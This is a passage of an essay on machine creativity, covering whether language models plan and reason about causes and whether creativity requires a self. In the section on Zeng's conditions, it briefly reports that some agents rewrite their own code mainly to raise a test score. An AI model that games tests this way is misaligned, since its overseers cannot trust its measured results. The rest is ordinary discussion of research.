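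Sameness also matters less in mathematics. If a thousand copies of Claude had found the same proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis would be just as true, and one copy would have been enough. But a thousand versions of the lighthouse story are worth little more than one, and a reader who has seen twenty will probably enjoy the next one less. A story's value therefore depends partly on what else its readers have read, which a checker could not work out from the story alone.

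But automatic checking alone does not produce novelty. Computers checked the programs in CreativeBench too, and the larger models still tended towards the usual solutions because those worked. An open conjecture is different because the usual methods have already failed, so any proof must contain something new. The checker also tests only whether a proof is correct. People had to decide that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and to read the five theorems at the end of those 17 million lines to confirm that they matched what Alpöge claimed.

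Fiction has no problem of this kind, where people know an answer is missing and have a sure way to recognise it. Instead of asking readers about one story at a time, researchers could at least give each reader in one group fifty stories by the same model, give each reader in another group fifty stories by different people, and compare how much each group enjoyed the last ten.

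## Whether generative systems plan ahead and reason about causes

A reader of fifty stories by one model may tire of them partly because the endings become easy to guess. A writer usually has to know where a story is going to keep its ending hidden, and critics of AI often doubt that a program producing one word at a time can plan that far ahead. Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, argues that no computer will ever write a story because, he says, stories depend on causes and computers can't reason about causes.

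People plan on very different scales. A poet words a line so that it ends in a rhyme, a novelist holds back a secret for 300 pages, a builder follows a plan for months, and an inventor works towards something nobody has seen. A system that can do one of these may be unable to do the others, so evidence about how a machine plans rhymes doesn't settle whether it could have imagined the aeroplane before one existed.

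### One-way neurons

In the Nautilus article *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, Fletcher argues that a computer can record that two things go together but not that one causes the other. He thinks brains can follow how one event in a story leads to another because neurons pass signals in only one direction. If neuron A sets off neuron Z, the brain can think "A causes Z". A computer's logic circuits compute AND, OR and NOT, which Fletcher treats as equations, and A = Z means the same as Z = A.

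Fletcher has since added an evolutionary account, in which the first neurons, more than 525 million years ago, served both seeing and acting. Seeing meant registering whether food was there, and it developed into logic. Acting let hunted animals surprise their hunters, as a moth does when it tumbles away from a bat, and it developed into the ability to imagine what could happen next. He thinks people have both abilities and computers have only logic.

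He is right that stories need causes. The woman planning the deer hunt expects the deer to bolt because she will frighten it, and a storyteller who couldn't represent that cause could only list events. His claim about neurons is much weaker. William Benzon, who writes about literature and computing, points out that a regular order of events isn't enough for causation, since night always follows day but day doesn't cause night. He also objects that a brain needn't share the structure of what it represents. The nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built links a farmer to some malt through a long chain of events, but nobody has shown that a row of neurons stores them in that order. Worms also have one-way neurons, so they can't explain why people tell stories and worms don't.

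Signals in a computer also run one way, from inputs to output, as Benzon notes. An AND circuit outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so nobody can work back from a 0 to the inputs that produced it. Programs differ from lists of equations too. In many programming languages, "x = x + 1" is an instruction to add 1 to x, though as an equation it could never be true.

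Fletcher answers that a computer's parts operate in time but the logic they run is timeless. This reply undermines his own argument, because if the direction of signals in a circuit doesn't determine what a computer can represent, the same is true of neurons and brains.

### Toothpaste and toothbrushes

Fletcher also appeals to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who has long criticised machine learning for confusing correlation with causation. Fletcher's example is a customer named Bob, who buys toothpaste and then a toothbrush. Bob buys both because he wants clean teeth, not because the first purchase causes the second.

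Pearl worked out how to calculate the difference. Suppose 500 of a shop's 1,000 customers want clean teeth. Each of them has an 80% chance of buying toothpaste and, independently, an 80% chance of buying a toothbrush. For the other 500, both chances are 10%. On average, 450 customers buy toothpaste and 325 of those also buy a toothbrush, which is 72%. Now suppose the shop gives everybody free toothpaste. This changes nobody's wish for clean teeth, so the share who buy a toothbrush is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. In Pearl's notation:

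*P*(toothbrush | toothpaste) = 0.72

*P*(toothbrush | *do*(toothpaste)) = 0.45

The first number describes what the shop observes, and the second describes what would happen if it intervened. Any computer can calculate both. Fletcher accepts that Pearl's method works but says that people have to perform some of its core steps. He has a point, because the sales figures alone could also mean that buying toothpaste reminds people to buy a toothbrush. Somebody has to suggest that wanting clean teeth explains both purchases. But a program can suggest this too, especially if it was trained on text in which people often explain why they do things, and it can propose the giveaway as a test. We need experiments to find out whether language models do this well, but running on logic circuits doesn't prevent them from doing it.

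The essay's boldest prediction was that "no computer will ever pen a short story". Language models now write millions of them, and Fletcher has explained this by saying that engineers programmed story structures into the models. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models develop their own strategies during training rather than having them programmed in, and that developers mostly don't know what those strategies are. Training on people's preferences may push models towards familiar plots, but that is different from programming in the plots.

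Fletcher has a better argument from chess. Chess programs improve by playing against themselves, while language models tend to get worse when they train on their own writing. He takes this as a sign that computers can't recognise a successful creation. But a chess program can detect a win, and a proof checker can determine just as clearly whether a model's proof is valid, so the contrast shows only that stories lack such a test.

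### A language model in 1633

*Theory Is All You Need*, by the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024), makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on hardware. It attributes prediction from past data to AI and contrasts this with the human habit of forming a theory and then looking for evidence. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. Developers trained the language models of early 2024 on about 13 trillion tokens, over 350,000 times as many. Yet children say things that go well beyond what they have heard, while language models, according to Felin and Holweg, mostly rephrase what somebody has already said.

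Felin and Holweg then imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then, and ask how it would respond to Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all the texts would put the Earth at the centre, so they expect the model to describe Galileo as deluded. It would probably respond more favourably to the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular among educated people. In their view, a model produces true statements only because people have made those statements more often than false ones.

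This overlooks how much a model's predictions depend on the prompt. Suppose that 98 of 100 texts on astronomy put the Earth at the centre and two put the Sun there. A model that simply followed these proportions would put the Sun at the centre 2% of the time when asked a general question. But if the prompt describes the phases of Venus, and only three of the texts mention them, including both that put the Sun at the centre, the proportion rises to two in three. This doesn't establish which view is correct, but a rare view can become the most likely continuation if the prompt contains the right evidence.

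Most educated people in 1633 would also have sided against Galileo. He had seen moons orbiting Jupiter through his telescope, while the imaginary model has only books. A fairer comparison would give the model his telescope observations and a way to get more.

Felin and Holweg are more persuasive about how people act before they have evidence. Many respected scientists doubted that a machine heavier than air could carry a person. The Wright brothers believed it could, and divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to measure. Felin and Holweg call this gap between what people believe and what the existing data support a data-belief asymmetry. The same asymmetry can also lead people to waste their lives on perpetual motion. A program can easily generate and test improbable ideas, but it would be much harder to work out in advance which one deserves years of effort.

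They also allow that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal issue on business strategy, still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, but objects to treating its title as a yes-or-no question. It distinguishes the mental tasks in strategy from how much discretion an organisation gives to AI, which also depends on whether anyone can check the results.

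### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared children, adults and language models on a simple kind of invention, achieving a goal without the usual tool. In one example, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the right answer because one can trace around it. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%. The language models ranged from about 8% to about 75%.

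A participant choosing at random would be right a third of the time. The weakest model did much worse because it kept choosing the associated object, which is the mistake Fletcher would expect from a machine that has learned only which things go together. The best model, GPT-4, made this mistake far less often. All the models tested are now very old. The task was also easier than inventing something from nothing, since the teapot was among the options, and a model's training text may have described people tracing around cups.

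A newer experiment tested whether language models could find out how something worked. Gopnik and other psychologists have long used a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the box needs two together. Young children are better than adults at discovering the two-blicket rule, apparently because adults expect a single cause. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version in which they could choose what to put on the box. The models usually worked out the one-blicket rule but, like adults, struggled with the two-blicket rule. They did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those that the results contradicted.

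This is evidence against both extremes. The models could choose interventions and draw conclusions about causes, which Fletcher thinks is impossible, but they relied too much on the familiar kind of cause, as Felin and Holweg would predict. Adults did too, so the bias doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### How a line finds its rabbit

Researchers can investigate whether a model plans by examining what happens inside it before it writes. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now old. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, it answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

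A model produces long lists of numbers as it processes each token, and these are hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to break the lists down into features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sound or an animal. This let them trace how one feature affected the next.

At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, because a comparison is a natural way to introduce a rabbit. They also made "rabbit" more probable at the end.

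To test whether these features affected the line, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Changing the features at any other point had no effect. The researchers also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

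Training a model to predict the next word also rewards it for looking further ahead. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so a poet's next word is easier to predict with some idea of where the line is going.

The finding has limits. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model. The finding also concerns a plan seven words long, a very small part of what psychologists mean by mental time travel.

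### Planning or improvising

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model produces a line one token at a time and chooses a rhyme when it reaches the end. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a program always prints the even numbers in order, an observer who examined its workings could predict its output ten steps ahead, even though the program hasn't planned anything. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates information that researchers can read out of a model from information that the model uses. It tests for use by transplanting internal state from a run with a different rhyme into the model and checking whether the ending changes.

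The even-numbers example comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and this representation must also shape the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

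Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reliably chose "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made these answers worse. Where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made its answers much better, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models therefore seemed to have the beginnings of the same ability.

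Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The largest model in this test rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly by improvising. Towards the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the change didn't lead to earlier words in the second line that made the new rhyme more likely. With the change still in place, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the second line's original wording as after its altered wording.

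Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 23 models in four families, including Qwen-3. They averaged a model's internal activity over 85 lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity at a single token was enough to change the rhyme. In one couplet, a line beginning "Soaring above" normally continued "where true joy will sing". When the model was steered towards words like "night", the line continued "bathed in a golden light".

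Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final rhyme, then had each model complete the remaining text. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than expected by chance, although the remaining text gave no cue to rhyme. They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan ahead.

The two studies disagree partly because they test different things. Maar and colleagues test whether a line makes its own ending more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether an altered line suits a new rhyme better than the original line did. The first test is easier to pass and may also have a flaw. Lines that rhyme with "night" are often about darkness or light, so steering may change the subject as well as the rhyme, and the subject alone could make "light" a likely ending. Together, the results are good evidence that models often prepare a rhyme in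 advance, and weaker evidence that small models arrange a whole line around it.

### Keeping the ending open

A plot requires a longer plan, and hiding that plan is part of the skill. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), Sui, Zhu and colleagues measured how well stories hide their endings. They paused a language model at nearly every sentence after the first tenth of each story and had it predict the ending 100 times. Another model judged how many predictions failed. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and goes up to see her room. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of 100 predictions about what would happen between them were still wrong.

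The table gives the average share of wrong predictions. The language-model stories came from ten systems near the top of a creative-writing leaderboard.

| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Amateurs (selected collection) | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| Amateurs (open website) | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Language models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

By contrast, the leaderboard's own judge, another language model, had given leading models between 82 and 84 points out of 100 and *The New Yorker* about 79. None of its 22 criteria directly measured tension, so a polished story that gave away its ending could still score well.

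Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a story can be unpredictable without being tense, for example if it ends with a random meteor strike. They asked five experts to rate the tension in six machine-written stories, and the ratings broadly agreed with their measure, with a rank correlation of 0.66. With only six stories, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance. The measure also uses one language model to predict what another has written, which may make machine stories look more predictable than they are. But that can't explain why the amateurs' stories were also easier to predict than those in *The New Yorker*.

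A predictable ending doesn't show that a model had no plan, since a crime writer can know who the murderer is from the start and still reveal it too early. Sui and colleagues' experiment with supplying a plan is more informative. Their system had a model break an admired story into seven scenes, adapt these to a new idea, and specify what each scene should reveal and hold back before writing the story. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrong predictions in the last fifth of the story rose from 13.7% to 34.0%, which closed about 43% of the gap with stories from *The New Yorker*. Two other leading models of the time also improved.

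So these models could follow a plot plan much better than they seemed to form one unprompted. The written plan may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also borrowed its structure from a good story and told the model to sustain tension. Sui and colleagues intend to test these parts separately. Human novelists also make outlines and borrow structures, so needing a written plan isn't a weakness unique to machines.

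### Longer projects and unfamiliar futures

A written plan also lets a system work on longer tasks. AI agents can save notes, files and partial results and read them again later, so a plan no longer has to fit into the model's activity at a line break. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software tasks agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best agent could then complete tasks that would take a skilled person about an hour. If that pace continued, the length would double three more times, to about eight hours, by December 2026.

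METR measured tasks by how long they take people, and an agent may finish a day's work much faster, so this figure doesn't show how long an agent can stick to a plan. Claude's unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026, before the proof, is a better example, because it kept working after hundreds of ideas had failed. This resembles the hunter preparing a second ambush in case the deer runs the other way. But the hunter also decided to hunt, while a person gave Claude its problem.

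The hardest ability to test is imagining a future unlike the past. The constitutions that models drafted for Ricaud and Galushko may show a failure to do this, because they let agents modify themselves but don't account for the effects of this unfamiliar ability. People might have missed those effects too.

The 1633 thought experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1900, give it tools for running experiments, and see whether it came up with a workable aeroplane. They would have to remove any later text that had slipped in and avoid hinting that flight was possible, since that belief was a large part of the Wright brothers' contribution.

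Even then, accuracy might be the wrong standard for stories. Fletcher credits H. G. Wells's novels with inspiring Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. Yet in *The War of the Worlds*, which Goddard read as a teenager, the Martians reach Earth by firing themselves from a giant gun. Wells gave Goddard a reason to think about travelling between planets, but Goddard had to find a better way to do it.

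## Whether creativity needs a self

Goddard worked on rockets for decades, and the work presumably changed how he saw the world. Some theorists think this change in the creator is what makes an activity creative. If so, a machine's stories and proofs could be new and valuable without the machine being creative, because it has no self for the work to change.

In *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, Gabora and Bach (2024) accept that AI is "undeniably creative" if creativity means novelty and usefulness. But they describe a tradition in India, which some cognitive scientists have adopted, of judging creativity by how much creating transforms the creator. Creativity in this sense requires a self, which they define as a bounded agent that organises and preserves itself, and is distinct from its environment but interacts with it.

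In Gabora and Bach's view, people have a self at two levels, the body and the worldview (a person's mental model of the world). A cut threatens the body, which responds by clotting the blood. A contradiction or an insult threatens the worldview, and the person responds with a run of thoughts aimed at resolving it. AI systems don't repair the hardware they run on, and their processing doesn't aim to restore their pride or make their beliefs consistent. Gabora and Bach say that AI systems "merely respond to our prompts", which makes them tools.

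### Ideas that prompt other ideas

Gabora and Bach's model of a self comes from research on the origin of life. It is very unlikely that any molecule on the early Earth triggered its own formation, but a group of molecules could have sustained itself if each one helped to trigger a reaction that made another. In a mind, ideas and memories take the place of the molecules, and mental operations, such as combining two ideas, that of the reactions.

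The model separates the elements a mind is given from those it produces. Given elements are innate, or come from other people or the senses. New elements come from interactions among existing ones, and a trigger speeds up an interaction that would otherwise happen slowly or not at all. Ganesh and Gabora (2022), in *A Dynamic Autocatalytic Network Model of Therapeutic Change*, give the example of a child who feels powerless, watches a Superman film and draws herself as a superhero. The ingredients are her view of herself and her drawing skills, the film is the trigger, and the drawing is the new element. An idea that is new for one person can be a given element for another. In Gabora and Steel (2021), *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, Alice has an idea and tells Bob. The idea is given for him, but anything he develops from it is his own.

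In *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization*, Gabora and Steel (2024) set two conditions for a self-sustaining network. Each step must have a trigger that is either given or produced by the network, and the network must be able to make all its ingredients from the given elements.

Gabora and Bach illustrate this with abstract elements, two given (f₁ and f₂) and three new (d₁, d₂ and d₃). The table keeps their triggers but takes its ideas and ingredients from the case of the woman whose deer meat was about to rot.

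| Step | Ingredients | Trigger | New idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₁ (damp makes meat rot) and f₂ (the air above a fire is dry) | Rain, and later d₂ | d₁: hang the meat above the fire |
| 2 | d₁ | f₂ | d₂: anything that keeps food dry will preserve it |
| 3 | d₂ | f₁ | d₃: store the dried meat off the damp ground |

At first the woman combines f₁ and f₂ only because it is raining. Once she has d₂, that general idea can make her think of the fire on a sunny day too. The network now meets both conditions, because d₂ triggers step 1, the given elements trigger the other two steps, and every ingredient is either given or comes from an earlier step. Without step 3 the rest would still sustain itself, but without step 2 she would again depend on the rain. This network represents Gabora's self-triggered recall.

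Large networks can become self-sustaining suddenly. *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness* (Vieira and Gabora, 2026) describes a simulation of 20 elements and 50 possible reactions, starting with three given elements. Vieira and Gabora varied the probability that any one element could trigger any one reaction. Below about 0.12, the largest self-sustaining set had fewer than five reactions. Above about 0.15, it quickly grew to include most of the 50 reactions. With 20 elements, these probabilities correspond to averages of 2.4 and 3 possible triggers per reaction. Vieira and Gabora offer the simulation only as an illustration of how random networks behave, and it does not show that a growing mind crosses such a threshold.

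### A new definition or an extra condition

Elsewhere, Gabora defines creativity as the process by which an intrinsically motivated individual restructures their worldview, often but not always producing an idea that others can see. This definition replaces the standard one rather than adding to it, because someone who changes their outlook but makes nothing can still count as creative. Ganesh and Gabora therefore treat psychotherapy as a creative collaboration whose product is the client's healthier worldview.

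Requiring self-transformation as well as novelty and value would exclude too much. A joke can be new and funny without changing the person who made it. Gabora herself says that some creative works are minor variations that involve little restructuring.

She objects to judging creativity by products because two people can reach the same idea, one by working it out alone and the other by slightly adjusting someone else's nearly identical idea. The first is surely more creative. This is a good reason to look at how an idea arose, but not to require a self, because Kronfeldner's test of whether the producer copied the idea distinguishes the two people just as well.

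No experiment can show which definition is right. But Gabora's theory of honing also implies that reworking their understanding helps people produce better ideas, and researchers could test that in machines. They could compare two agents built on the same language model, one that reorganises everything it has stored after each project and one that only adds to it. If the first agent's later work were consistently more original and valuable, something like self-transformation would be useful for creativity even in the ordinary sense. If there were no difference, Gabora and Bach's condition would matter only to people who already accepted their definition.

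### Creativity without a creator

Biological evolution is a difficult case for anyone who thinks creativity requires a self. Organisms may have selves, but the process that produced them doesn't have a worldview or try to preserve itself. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, argue that evolution is creative anyway. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the horned dinosaurs that include *Triceratops*. Evolution produced a wide variety of forms from their basic plan of nose horn, brow horns and neck frill.

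Currie and Turner find evolutionary versions of all three of Boden's kinds of creativity. A horse and a donkey producing a mule is combinational. A population exploring possible body forms as selection favours the fitter variants is exploratory. The evolution of many-celled bodies was transformational, because it allowed much larger organisms and cells that specialise in different tasks.

Many philosophers think only purposeful activity can be creative. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, apply a similar requirement to AI art, saying that real creativity must express agency as well as produce something new and valuable. Currie and Turner reply that purpose matters mainly for praise and blame. Evolution can't earn praise, but its products can still be original and valuable. They also suggest calling a process creative if its products deserve certain kinds of aesthetic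 attention.

The comparison with Boden is more convincing than starting from products. Snowflakes are varied and beautiful too, but few people would call freezing creative. Evolution differs from freezing because it keeps what works and builds on it. That difference doesn't involve a self, so it counts against requiring a self for creativity in general. Gabora and Bach could accept this and say they are describing human creativity.

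### Agents with notes and timers

"Merely respond to our prompts" was a fair description of most chatbots in 2024, but agents now also respond to files, error messages, timers and one another. Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and within days agents had written more than 120,000 posts, including discussions of trade unions and of a religion they called Crustafarianism. But a person had to register each agent and tell it what to post about, and a timer called a heartbeat regularly prompted it to take part. Prompts from people are therefore no longer the only thing that sets these systems going, though their aims still come mostly from people.

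Gabora has changed her view of the structure of AIs. In 2024 she and Bach wrote that current AIs were not autocatalytic, meaning that they were not networks that sustain themselves in this way. Vieira and Gabora now think that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do have autocatalytic structure. They suggest that a self-sustaining network forms when a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt, and dissolves when the task changes. This network serves the user's goals, not the model's own.

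The formal conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them shows little. Vieira and Gabora count the prompt among the given elements. A pocket calculator adding a column of figures would then qualify, because the input or an earlier result triggers each step and supplies its ingredients. The difference between a self and a calculator must be that the self's network lasts after the outside trigger has gone, as the woman's did after the rain.

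An agent with lasting memory could meet that requirement. It might save d₂ as a note, read it a week later and apply it to a problem nobody had connected with meat. Long-term goals would give it more triggers. Being able to revise its own work would add less, because correcting a program isn't the same as changing one's understanding of the world. Vieira and Gabora note that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, whereas people sometimes reorganise what they know when something new conflicts with it. An agent that rewrote its notes when they conflicted with something new could partly make up for its fixed parameters.

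An agent that kept its notes in order only because its task required it would still lack self-preservation. It isn't obvious why creativity should need bodily self-preservation, since Gabora notes that inspired people may forget to eat. Preserving a worldview is more relevant, and researchers could look for it by adding to an agent's notes a contradiction unrelated to its current task. If the agent found the contradiction without being asked, resolved it and then handled other subjects differently, that would be evidence of a self in Gabora and Bach's sense. If it left the contradiction alone until a user complained, that would support their description of AI as a tool.

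### Noticing, acting and learning

Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, proposes a condition that requires neither consciousness nor a self of this kind. A creative machine has to notice what is wrong or missing in its surroundings, act on it, observe the results and learn from them. It must also be able to change what it treats as the problem. The woman might find that thick pieces of smoked meat still rot inside, and cut the next ones thinner. She might also decide that the real problem is having too much meat at once, and share it with another camp. Zeng thinks changing the problem like this distinguishes creativity from routine optimisation.

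He judges that current systems partly qualify. Programs that automate scientific research can propose hypotheses, run experiments and revise their ideas, but people usually choose the field and the standard of success. Some agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do better, though often only to raise a test score. Language models and ordinary agents mostly work on problems people give them.

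This condition is easier to test for than a self. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a large piece of software with no instructions except to look after it. It would count in the agent's favour if it found a serious problem nobody had listed, fixed it, checked weeks later whether the fix had helped and changed what it monitored as a result. An agent that only worked through the reported faults would fail the test. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers stopped it building on its best programs, which is some evidence that learning from results helps.

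That doesn't make the condition necessary for every creative act. A poet may write a good poem without ever learning what readers thought of it. Zeng counts changes to ideas and symbols as actions, so he could say that the poet acted on each draft and observed the result. But a language model revising its own draft seems to do the same, so the condition would then exclude much less than he intends.

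Two of Zeng's ten requirements concern ethics. A creative machine must consider values and possible harms, and must support people's ability to live and decide for themselves. These are sensible requirements for a machine, but they don't belong in an account of creativity. People can invent ingenious frauds, and a machine that did the same would be dangerous but no less inventive.

### Speech that nothing compels

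*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, also from 2026, argues that creativity requires freedom. It distinguishes productivity, the ability to make endless new structures, from creativity, the ability to use them in ways that suit the situation without being compelled by it. The argument goes back to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words when something acted on it but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said. Chatbots now do this, so the modern version relies on an addition by his follower Géraud de Cordemoy, who looked for speech with no fixed connection to the speaker's state or surroundings.

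Chomsky made a similar point in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain speech as a response to stimuli. A woman sitting by a fire may talk about the flames, her brother's ankle or a deer she saw last year, or say nothing. If she mentions the deer, we can claim that something reminded her of it, but we could not have named the stimulus beforehand. We can name it for a language model, which produces text only when it receives a prompt. The paper extends this to agents, whose actions may come much later but can still be traced to a person's instructions or a timer. On this view, even an AI's disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős is productivity, however valuable.

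Unlike Fletcher's argument from one-way neurons, this one doesn't deny that machines can reason. Its weakness is that it compares the timing of a model's writing with the content of what a person says. A request for a story explains why a model wrote something, but not why it wrote about a lighthouse. People also produce creative work on request, as Michelangelo did when the Pope commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling. He could have refused, but that is a separate issue from whether the ceiling is creative.

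The paper anticipates the reply that a model's choice of words is partly random. It argues that randomness isn't freedom, and that a model's words are appropriate only in that they serve human purposes. But the paper also relies on other people's judgement to decide when human speech is appropriate. It is also unclear why a timer should count as an outside cause. A timer that is part of the agent seems comparable to the hunger that sends a person out to hunt.

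People always have some input, while an idle model has none, so a fairer comparison would leave an agent running for months with a camera, its own notes and no assigned task. Observers would see everything that had recently reached the agent and everything that had recently happened around a person, then try to predict what each would talk about next. If the agent's topics were much easier to predict, even though its remarks were just as fitting as the person's, that would support the contrast between people and machines. If both were equally predictable, it would be hard to argue that only the machine was compelled.
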